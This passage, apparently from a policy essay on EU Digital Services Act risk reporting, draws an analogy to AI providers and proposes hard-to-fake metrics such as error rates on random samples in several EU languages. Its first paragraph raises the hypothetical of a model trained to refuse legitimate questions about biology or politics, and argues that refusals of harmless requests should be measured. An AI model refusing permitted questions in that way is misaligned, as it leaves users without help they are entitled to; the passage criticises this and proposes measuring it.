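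Too much caution could also harm users. Ross warned that the DSA might lead platforms to remove too much lawful content over time, and said nobody could yet tell whether this was happening. An AI provider might similarly train a model to refuse legitimate questions about biology or politics. To detect this, the provider's assessment would need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, as well as how often it helps with dangerous ones.

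ECNL and the Knight-Georgetown Institute want clearer guidance because reports lack evidence, while Karathanasis wants it because companies do unnecessary work. But Burnat and Davidson's model suggests that if the guidance only lists documents to produce, companies will produce them and do nothing more. The Commission could instead ask for a few results that are difficult to fake, such as error rates on random samples in several EU languages, and drop some of the procedural descriptions that fill the reports today.
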